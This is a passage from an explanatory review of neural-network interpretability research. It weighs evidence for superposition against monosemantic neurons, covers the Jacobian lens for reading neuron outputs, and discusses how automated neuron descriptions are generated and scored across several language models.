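When several concepts are present, their patterns add together. A later layer detects each concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's pattern.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Cat" readout | "Car" readout | "Piano" readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
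| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Piano | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5. If the later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, these errors disappear, and the network has stored three concepts in two neurons. When two concepts are present, each appears at half its real strength, and when all three are present, the patterns cancel and every readout is zero.

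Superposition suits concepts that are rare and seldom appear together. If each of three concepts is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of inputs, which is about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them. If each is instead present in 50% of inputs, two or more occur together in 50% of inputs.

In this network, neuron 1 responds to all three concepts. It groups cars with pianos only because of how the geometry worked out, and another training run might have grouped cats with pianos instead. A researcher would therefore learn almost nothing by asking what the things that activate the neuron have in common.

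### The evidence in 2023

Early studies of language models seemed to fit this picture. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons at a time, and found clear examples both of neurons with one meaning and of superposition. That year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, and Cammarata explains that this meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

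These results show that people and programs could not explain most neurons with the methods of the time, but they do not show why. The neurons could have responded to mixtures of unrelated concepts, or the methods could have been too weak.

### Cats, cars and the letter V

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in an informal essay that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, and described the essay in its subtitle as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had helped write the 2020 article that made much of this evidence famous, and had been convinced by it.

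The new interpretation of 4e:55 is that it detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that the neuron's activation is also positive for the pointed faces of foxes, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and negative for round faces, balls and wheels. According to this account, the old method misled researchers. To see what a neuron detects, they had adjusted an artificial image step by step until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, this process tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.

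The V-shape reading improves on "cats and cars" in one important way, by covering things that are neither. It also makes testable predictions. A V drawn on a blank page should activate the neuron, and a cat photographed so that its face looks round should not.

The other famous example is a circuit in which a neuron for cars feeds a group of neurons for dogs. In 2020 the researchers thought that the network was storing information about cars across unrelated neurons, so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, and feed later circuits for both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind that superposition predicts.

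### Retraining InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, and reinterpreting two examples doesn't explain why. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made it hard for deep layers to learn. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

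If a shortage of neurons had caused InceptionV1's neurons to respond to unrelated things, a network with the same number of neurons, trained on the same photographs, should have had the problem to the same degree. The comparison is therefore good evidence that superposition was not the main cause in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about more crowded networks, such as language models, which have far more to represent. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons for a task with 1,000 classes, or about one neuron per class.

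Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will use the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata found instead that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds.

In the most extreme test 高 describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer normally contains many curve detectors, each for a different angle. In the reduced network, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten of these detectors, two other neurons covered round shapes, and all 10 neurons in the layer were still interpretable.

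A defender of superposition could reply that curves are the wrong thing to test, because they appear in nearly every photograph and superposition works only for concepts that are rarely present together. On this view, a network without enough room for common concepts should merge or drop them, as this one did. The 300-fold comparison avoids this problem because it includes late layers, where neurons respond to rarer things.

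The other reply is that broad neurons might still carry fine distinctions together. Suppose a small network has three neurons that all respond to every kind of car, but in slightly different proportions for sports cars and minivans. Each neuron would correctly be labeled "car". But if the network could still tell sports cars and minivans apart, the difference would lie in the pattern across the three neurons, and someone who examined them one at a time would miss it. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the smaller networks lose the fine distinctions that their individual neurons no longer seem to make.

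### How a neuron comes to respond to several things

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to more than one thing, but thinks the things are usually related. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect similar ones, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to a pair of letters and an unrelated phrase. The least legible neurons Cammarata could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 had also developed by adding patterns close to those they already detected.

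The weakness of this idea is that a long enough chain can connect almost any two things if researchers may use any kind of similarity at each step. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli, with each step reasonable on its own. The "diy" case is more convincing than the broccoli example because Cammarata followed neurons through training instead of guessing the steps from the finished network.

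Some neurons in language models may seem to respond to unrelated things only because a single word has several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that activates for both "lender" and "riverside". It would count as storing two unrelated concepts under the usual measures of superposition, but it may just respond to the word "bank", which has both meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore separate overlap that comes from a shared word from overlap that comes from shared meaning, and argue that the usual measures do not distinguish the two.

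### How many neurons have one job

For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B:

| Share of neuron poles | Judgement |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. These results differ greatly from the 1.7% of 2023, but the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then.

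If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons can have two jobs, one for each sign. The remaining poles are also numerous. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, and 2–4% of those is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Cammarata warns that the figures depend on several cutoffs and asks readers to treat them as a rough indication. The most important cutoff is how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose it responds strongly to 1,000 passages, all about the Titanic, and weakly to 9,000 others, of which 5,000 concern ships or steam power and 4,000 have no obvious connection. If weak activations are ignored, the neuron responds only to the Titanic, but if they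 are included, only 10% of the passages are about the Titanic and 40% are unexplained. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things, and that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations in small samples were considered.

Whether a neuron responds to unrelated things also depends on what counts as one thing. A neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages can be described as having one function or two. Tigges and colleagues, whose technical paper accompanies the essay, make the same point and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Errors can also go the other way. An automated tool that looked only at the text before each activation attributed several unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, when often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

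### Reading what neurons write

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a single meaning, because it may do the same thing in every case. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer. Shone and Dunlap used this idea in November 2026 to answer three objections to studying neurons: that they respond to unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

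Shone and Dunlap needed a way to read a neuron's output vector. In the last layer the unembedding matrix is enough, but in earlier layers the rest of the network transforms the vector before it reaches that matrix. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which the 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced to correct for this.

The J-lens is based on small nudges. If someone slightly changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final residual stream changes at that position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian gives the size and direction of these changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

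$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average keeps what a direction tends to make the model write across many contexts, and loses effects peculiar to one prompt. For a neuron with output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, multiplying by this matrix and then by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token:

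$$\text{scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}$$

A positive activation promotes the highest-scoring tokens, and a negative one promotes the lowest-scoring.

The weather neuron from the toy model shows what the correction does. Its output vector is (0, 0.25), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 2) for "rain" and (1, −2) for "sun". Read directly, the neuron raises "rain" by 0.5 and lowers "sun" by 0.5. If the same neuron is in an earlier layer, and the layers after it swap the two numbers in the residual stream, its vector becomes (0.25, 0) by the output and raises both words by 0.25. The corrected reading therefore shows that the neuron promotes talk about the weather in general, which the direct reading misses.

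Hugging Face's article describes a test of the lens on the open model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, before the model's output had settled. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction in a similar question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. So the directions can carry information that the model uses, though not reliably. In a larger test of such swaps, the answer changed to the intended one in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

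### What Shone and Dunlap found

Using these readings, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The three-concept example shows why this counts against superposition. When a car is present, neuron 1 has an activation of −0.5, which adds 0.25 to the readouts for both "car" and "piano". Neuron 2 adds 0.75 to "car" and subtracts 0.75 from "piano", so the totals come out right. In such a network, a neuron adds unrelated concepts together, and other neurons cancel the unwanted ones. If real neurons did this often, Shone and Dunlap should have seen it in more than 1% of cases.

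They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If each layer had its own code, a researcher comparing neurons or tracing a circuit through a model would have to translate between layers before seeing that two neurons both write "John".

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which agrees with the evidence that facts are spread out. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable, if each neuron contributes an understandable part. This is weaker than claiming that one neuron holds the fact, and it leaves open how well someone could predict the model's answer from the parts alone.

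Shone and Dunlap used the lens and also tested hypotheses by switching neurons off. Still, their 1% estimate concerns what neurons output, so it doesn't conflict with the observation that the same neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Someone who wants to use neurons as detectors, for example to flag dangerous text, still has to deal with a neuron that fires for both password crackers and Gospels.

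### Doubts about the J-lens

The J-lens describes every direction by single tokens, and "bank" is the same token whether it refers to money or a river. A neuron that promotes "bank" in both senses would therefore seem to write one concept, so neurons may be less specific than the lens suggests. The lens also has no good way to describe a concept that takes several tokens to express, and according to Hugging Face's article, it can miss information that the model does not represent in a form ready to be put into words.

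Its usefulness also varies with depth. According to the paper that introduced it, the readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that in late layers the readings converge on the word the model is about to write.

Averaging can hide what a neuron does. If a neuron raises the logit of "rain" by 0.5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, the average is zero. If it promotes "John" in 90% of contexts and something else in the rest, the lens will mainly show "John". The lens gives each output vector one list of words, so it can't show that the vector's effects vary by context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that very noisy values from some positions in the text corrupt the average. Their revised lens sorts activations into groups, computes a Jacobian for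 each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

The lens is also a linear approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses it as the best linear estimate of how a small change affects what the model will write, and examines the bias when the change is large. The gradient is also inaccurate for large changes, which is why it missed the multiplication neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

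In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. A fixed direction therefore need not have a fixed meaning. This could apply to neurons, because a neuron's output vector is a fixed direction whose strength varies. But Hewitt deliberately trained vectors to have this property. Nobody has shown that the output vectors of ordinary neurons often have it, and Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggest that those output vectors' effects are fairly stable.

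### What defenders of superposition can still say

The best place to look for superposition may be in weak activations, which these studies give the least weight. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier research at Anthropic, describes an attempt to discourage superposition by replacing the function that computes each neuron's activation. More neurons became interpretable, but the model performed worse. An extra normalisation step restored its performance, and the researchers came to believe that it did so partly because superposition was being "smuggled through in smaller activations". If that can happen in other models, a neuron could have one clear function when it fires strongly and represent parts of many unrelated concepts when it fires weakly. Cammarata's 97% figure would then be correct for strong activations but would be little evidence about weaker ones.

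Superposition may exist in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in well-trained models that are close to their full capacity. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream than in the neurons. In Qwen3-8B, 442,368 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 of their output vectors could be at right angles to one another.

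High-dimensional space makes this less of a problem than it sounds. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. If $k$ concepts of equal strength are present, the others disturb the readout of any one of them by about

$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{4096}},$$

compared with a signal of 1. For 100 concepts the noise is about 0.16, which a later neuron could ignore by staying silent below a threshold. For 1,000 it is about 0.5.

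Linsefors thinks that if the neurons also used superposition, there would be too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into parts and finds fewer working parts than neurons in the MLP layers. If that count is right, the first claim in the argument against reading neurons is false, at least for those layers, because they have more neurons than separate things to compute. But the count depends on the method, which may merge separate parts.

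This middle position would explain why the two sides get different results. Researchers who study the residual stream would keep finding more concepts than dimensions, while those who study single neurons would find that most of them are interpretable.

### An observation that could separate the views

If superposition puts concepts together because they rarely appear at the same time, two concepts that activate the same neuron should be no more closely related than two chosen at random. If neurons instead start responding to concepts similar to those they already respond to, the two should usually be related. Comparing pairs that share a neuron with random pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

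Researchers could collect neurons with at least two distinct responses, at weak as well as strong activations, and describe each response separately. They would mix pairs of descriptions from the same neuron with random pairs from different neurons, and ask people who don't know which are which to judge whether each pair is related. The random pairs are essential because people are good at inventing connections. If raters accept 90% of the same-neuron pairs and 30% of the random ones, neurons group related things, but if they accept 40% and 35%, the raters are imagining most of the connections.

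Raters could still overlook a real connection, such as the V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, which few people would have guessed. For pairs that raters judge unrelated, researchers could propose a common property and test it on new images or texts. They could also check saved copies of the model from earlier in training to see whether one response grew out of the other, which superposition gives no reason to expect.

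In a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study that will test the 90% estimate. Asking people to find one main function for each neuron would show how often they succeed, but measuring how much of that success comes from the neurons would require a comparison with random pairs.

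## Whether a short description can capture a neuron

Any estimate of how many neurons have one main function depends on being able to describe that function. Even a small language model has far too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write and score the descriptions. The meaning of a high score depends on which activations and texts the test uses.

### How programs write and score descriptions

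Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, refined the method and applied it to both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large collection of chats and web pages, and collect the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest. For the negative pole, collect those on which it is lowest.
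2. Show 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, to a language model called the explainer, and ask it what they have in common. Repeat this until there are 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each description to a second model, the simulator, along with 25 new passages: the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on every token, from 0 to 10.
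4. Score each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and keep the best one.

With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activations on "Fishermen expect rain before noon" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulator given the description "words for wet weather" predicts 10 on "rain" and 0 elsewhere, which scores 0.97. If the description is "words about weather and the sea", the simulator also predicts 10 on "Fishermen", and the score falls to 0.53.

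Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can get very different scores. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises with the number of candidates, quickly at first and then more slowly.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly, with an average score of 0.151. It also reported that the method worked worse on larger models and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. A year later, Choi and colleagues compared their automated descriptions of 100 neurons with a human expert's. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, even though the expert could revise each description after seeing its score. Describing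 every neuron cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

These averages aren't directly comparable, because the two projects used different models, texts and simulators. The simulator alone makes a large difference. Choi and colleagues had trained theirs on similar automated descriptions, and when they used a general-purpose model instead, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions still scored higher than the human expert's, but the 0.61 partly reflects the simulator's training on descriptions of this kind. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The models that wrote these descriptions are also several generations old, so the scores don't show what is possible now.

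### The same neuron on different texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on where the passages come from. They ran BERT on four collections of text and looked at the ten sentences in each that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from online questions asked what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who saw only one collection would have found a clear pattern and written a confident description.

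Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which mix all the neurons together. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of ten sentences that lay furthest along these directions, so the patterns are not evidence that the neurons are special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns by the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and the ten furthest in any direction are often neighbours, so they often resemble one another. The four collections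 of sentences also occupy separate regions, so different sentences are furthest out in each.

The result doesn't transfer directly to neurons in MLP layers, because Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of BERT's final-layer sentence vector. Unlike an entry of the residual stream, an MLP neuron passes its input through its own non-linear function, which favors aligning concepts with single neurons. In AlexNet, whose units also have such a function, a random rotation removed most of the matches between units and concepts.

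Some neurons in BERT had a consistent relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections of text into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent. So a neuron can have a stable meaning that its ten strongest examples don't reveal. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any description on several collections of text.

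### Missed firings and false alarms

A description can include cases in which the neuron doesn't fire, or miss cases in which it does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both kinds of error in 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled these from the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which covered about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the model's total.

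A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit each of GPT-4's neuron descriptions and put each one in a sentence. The neuron fired on 64% of them. A neuron described as "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. In a large body of text, the description fitted only 50% of the places where the neuron fired. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random had a combined score of 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the ones GPT-4 wrote for them, so GPT-4's descriptions contain real information.

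Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This makes the 50% figure harsher than it looks, because missing a faint activation counts as much as missing a strong one, and the 64% figure more lenient, because even a faint activation counted as a success. Someone who defends the descriptions and regards weak activations as noise can therefore discount part of the shortfall in the 50% figure, but not the shortfall in the 64% figure.

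Huang and colleagues trace the high scores of these often wrong descriptions to the test passages. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", as the description predicts, so the mistake would show only if a random passage contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, and the description would nearly always get a perfect score even though the neuron ignores one of the two years. Choi and colleagues also used only five random passages per neuron.

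Descriptions in ordinary language can also be too vague to test. More than 30% of those written by GPT-4 contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues quote the description "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", from which a reader can't tell whether the neuron should fire on 1995.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment tested whether descriptions can identify neurons that the model uses. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a description such as "verbs" had scored for them, patched the highest-ranked ones with their values from another sentence, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. On most tasks, this worked about as well as patching neurons at random. Descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Ranking neurons by how selectively they fired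 on the relevant words worked much better than using descriptions, although that ranking had the advantage of using the test sentences.

Huang and colleagues never found a task in which patching one neuron changed the output as predicted. The descriptions could still be correct if each neuron contributes only a small part of the behaviour. The comparison between rankings is stronger evidence against the descriptions. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively on the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so the layer contained neurons that mattered for the task, but GPT-4's descriptions were little help in finding them.

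### What the strongest examples leave out

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover only the strongest activations, and that neurons with a large effect on an output sometimes have activations outside that range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2026 study of several language models, finds that a neuron's activations on different concepts tend to fall into separate ranges with little overlap, so a description based on the highest range would miss the concepts in the others. The East Africa neuron in CLIP is an example, since its medium activations concerned something else.

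The examples that activate a neuron most strongly also don't show how it affects the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would be true in either case. The description of the "John" neuron, which omits the name, comes from the database of Choi and colleagues.

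Newer methods include the effect on the model's output in the description. For groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model up to 100 passages, each with Llama's top three predictions before and after the group was removed. They asked it for one sentence on what the group does, a description of a typical passage detailed enough for someone to write more like it, and a statement of what removing the group changes. A reader can check the last two directly by writing new passages and removing the group.

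### Descriptions of a 2026 model

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire gave the fullest reply to these objections in November 2026, in the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In this model, a shared expert also runs on every token.

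Tigges and colleagues describe three ways in which neurons could have proved useless as units of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. The inputs that drive a neuron to extreme values might be too varied for a short description to cover. Or no description might be precise enough to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the loss had been 2.0, a rise of 2.9% would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%, a small change for such a large cut. This doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because a neuron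 that is weak on one token may be strong on the next.

They also found that a neuron has most of its effect on later layers when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If that is right, descriptions of the strongest examples cover most of the neuron's effect, and the objection about weak activations is much less serious for this model.

Next, they looked for distinct roles within each neuron. For many of its firings, they traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far more causal effect than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

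This claim differs from "most neurons respond to one kind of thing". Tigges and colleagues deliberately group firings by what the neuron does in the network, and treat the similarity of the texts as a secondary question. Firings on unrelated subjects, like those of the "John" neuron, could therefore belong to one mode. The finding addresses the concern that a neuron has many jobs better than the concern that its strongest examples seem unrelated.

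### Why random text is an easy comparison

Tigges and colleagues had research agents, AI models that run their own experiments, write the descriptions. A judge model then read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the passages on which the neuron should stay silent were chosen at random.

Researchers now commonly test a description of a neuron by using it to predict when the neuron is active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this test to a network designed to use few of its neurons at once. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, ten on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was silent. Accuracy averaged 86.6% over 100 neurons. Guessing would score 50%, and an ordinary network with the same loss scored only about 61%,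 which shows that the test isn't trivial.

But random text is unlikely to expose a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about the Titanic, half of the test passages make it fire, and 1% of random text is about ships. The table shows how accurate a perfect judge would be with each description. The last description fits 60% of the passages on which the neuron fires.

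| Description | Silent passages are random text | Half are about other ships | All are about other ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Titanic" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Ships" | 99.5% | 75% | 50% |
| "The sinking of the Titanic" | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The description "ships" looks almost perfect when tested against random text, even though the neuron fires for only one ship. The test does penalise descriptions that are too narrow, so an accuracy of 95% suggests that the descriptions cover most of the firings in the test. It is much weaker evidence that the neuron fires on everything they cover.

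The test would be harder if the passages on which the neuron doesn't fire were chosen to resemble the description. Huang and colleagues did something close to this. They wrote sentences to fit each description and found that the neuron did not fire on 36% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95%, because the models, the descriptions and the definition of firing differ. Choi and colleagues reached a similar view from practice. They found that people who used their descriptions to steer a model needed to know in which related contexts a neuron would not fire, and they recommended a score that measures this.

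### Putting a description in place of the neuron

In another test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. If the description is good, this should undo the damage. They express the result as a share of the damage that the test could possibly undo:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

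Each $L$ is the model's loss, and $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the loss after the best restoration the test allows. The average recovery was 73%. Suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and the best possible restoration lowers it to 2.002. Recovering 73% of that 0.008 difference would lower the loss to about 2.004, so the description would have reversed 58% of the increase caused by ablation.

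Recovery is a better measure than correlation in one respect, because it gives most weight to the tokens on which a wrong activation would hurt the model's predictions, while correlation treats every token in the test alike. It also partly addresses the finding that descriptions had little causal value, because it tests the description in place of the neuron in the running model.

However, this tests only whether a description predicts the neuron's activation, and people usually also want it to describe the neuron's effect. The simulated activation still multiplies the neuron's real output vector, which determines what the neuron promotes or suppresses. A description of the "John" neuron could therefore score well by listing the right contexts without mentioning the name, because the output vector would still supply "John".

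Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turned a similar test into a training method. One language model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The method describes the whole residual stream at one position in one text, so it doesn't show what any single neuron does across texts. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so the two models could in principle arrive at wording that helps rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

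Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new passages, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be very unlikely if the descriptions had picked up accidental features of the collection, so each description names something sufficient to make its neuron fire. The description may still be incomplete, since a passage about Colorado would make the Colorado neuron fire strongly whether or not the description mentioned tornadoes.

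### Other models

The sparsity figures all came from one model. Later that month, inneratom-ai published a study of 23 open models. Seventeen were dense, meaning they had no experts and ran every neuron on every token, and the other six had experts. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number rose in all four dense families:

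| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column doesn't show that Gemma 3 scales worse than Granite.

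Explaining everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token would require reading 286,000 descriptions, even if every description were perfect. A single behaviour can involve far fewer neurons, such as the 18 in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit. The method may also overstate the number, because it keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which are not necessarily those that most affect the output. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how much work it takes to explain a whole model than about whether any one neuron can be described.

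To stay within the permitted loss, the largest Gemma 3 model has to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, so the average neuron has to be kept on 21.5% of tokens. Only 6% of a neuron's activations fall above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions limited to that range would therefore leave out weaker activations that make up at least 72% of those the model needs. The strongest activations probably have a disproportionate effect, so the descriptions would miss less than 72% of the total effect. But strength and importance seem to match less closely in dense models than Tigges and colleagues found in their model.

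In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of activations, or 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. That figure excludes the shared expert, which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. When all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% were enough.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only text about cooking, the text that most strongly activates each of that expert's neurons will be about cooking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard method that groups similar tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the selectivity in these two models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B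 and warns that the result might differ, because that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

### Other texts

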